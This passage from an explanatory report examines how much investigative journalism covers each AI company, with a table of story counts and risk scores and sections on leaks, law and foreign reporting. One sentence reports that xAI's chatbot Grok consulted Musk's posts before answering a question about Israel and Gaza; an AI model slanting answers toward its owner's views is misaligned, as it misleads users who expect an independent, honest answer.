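| Meta | 419 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 405 | 2.9 | 1 |
| xAI | 99 | 6.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 99 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 1.5 | 0 |

The other two major stories were about data labeling companies. Google received almost as much attention as OpenAI but was the subject of only two major stories, neither of which came from inside Google DeepMind. A different list of 20 might include more stories about Google, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

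Leaks explain more of the change. After OpenAI briefly dismissed Altman, safety researchers left, and the company released most former employees from their promises of silence, reporters had many more people to call. Each investigation also makes the next one easier, because people with a complaint learn which reporters to contact.

Anthropic has had fewer public disputes and gets less coverage, with 4% of the articles about AI companies in Carma's study, compared with 22% for OpenAI. Its low risk score could mean either that it behaves better or that reporters know less about it.

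Reporters have had less need for leaks at xAI because much of what went wrong there happened in public. For example, a blog post in Finke and Casper's collection showed that xAI's chatbot, Grok, looked up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Such public failures help explain how xAI could have the highest risk score without appearing on the list of major stories. But reporters can't learn from a public chatbot what xAI's staff knew about a problem or whether they warned anyone.

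Chinese labs get even less scrutiny, at least in English. Finke and Casper's automated search found only ten suitable negative stories about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so they added 15 by hand. One of the DeepSeek stories reported an accusation by OpenAI, a competitor rather than an insider, that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. A Chinese employee who talks to a foreign reporter takes a much greater risk than an American one, and the Chinese government controls the domestic press. Outsiders can download and test many Chinese models, but they learn little about the companies that way.

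The law matters within the West too, though probably less. American lawsuits gave reporters Meta's internal messages about chatbots and sworn testimony about Altman. Google DeepMind is based in London, where publishers sued for libel usually have to prove that what they printed was true. That may discourage some stories, but British newspapers have investigated AI companies.

### Investigations from outside the United States

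The London-based Financial Times revealed how little time OpenAI gave its safety testers. The Guardian investigated the people who rate Google's AI answers, and Equal Times looked into Scale AI's pay in the Philippines. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit, has a team that covers large technology companies, according to the program for the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

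American outlets produced the best-known investigations of data labelers in Kenya and the Philippines. Local journalists may do important work on such stories without getting the same attention. Chilean reporters, for example, covered Google's proposed data center before Karen Hao wrote about it in *Empire of AI*.

Most countries have no frontier lab, so their reporters can investigate more by looking at how local companies and governments use AI. In Denmark, 42% of companies used it in 2025, but Vestergaard and colleagues found few articles about companies that had decided against it or got little use from it. They want journalists to check whether AI delivers what companies promise. A Danish reporter can do this without a source at OpenAI, for example by asking a local firm whether its new chatbot saved any time.
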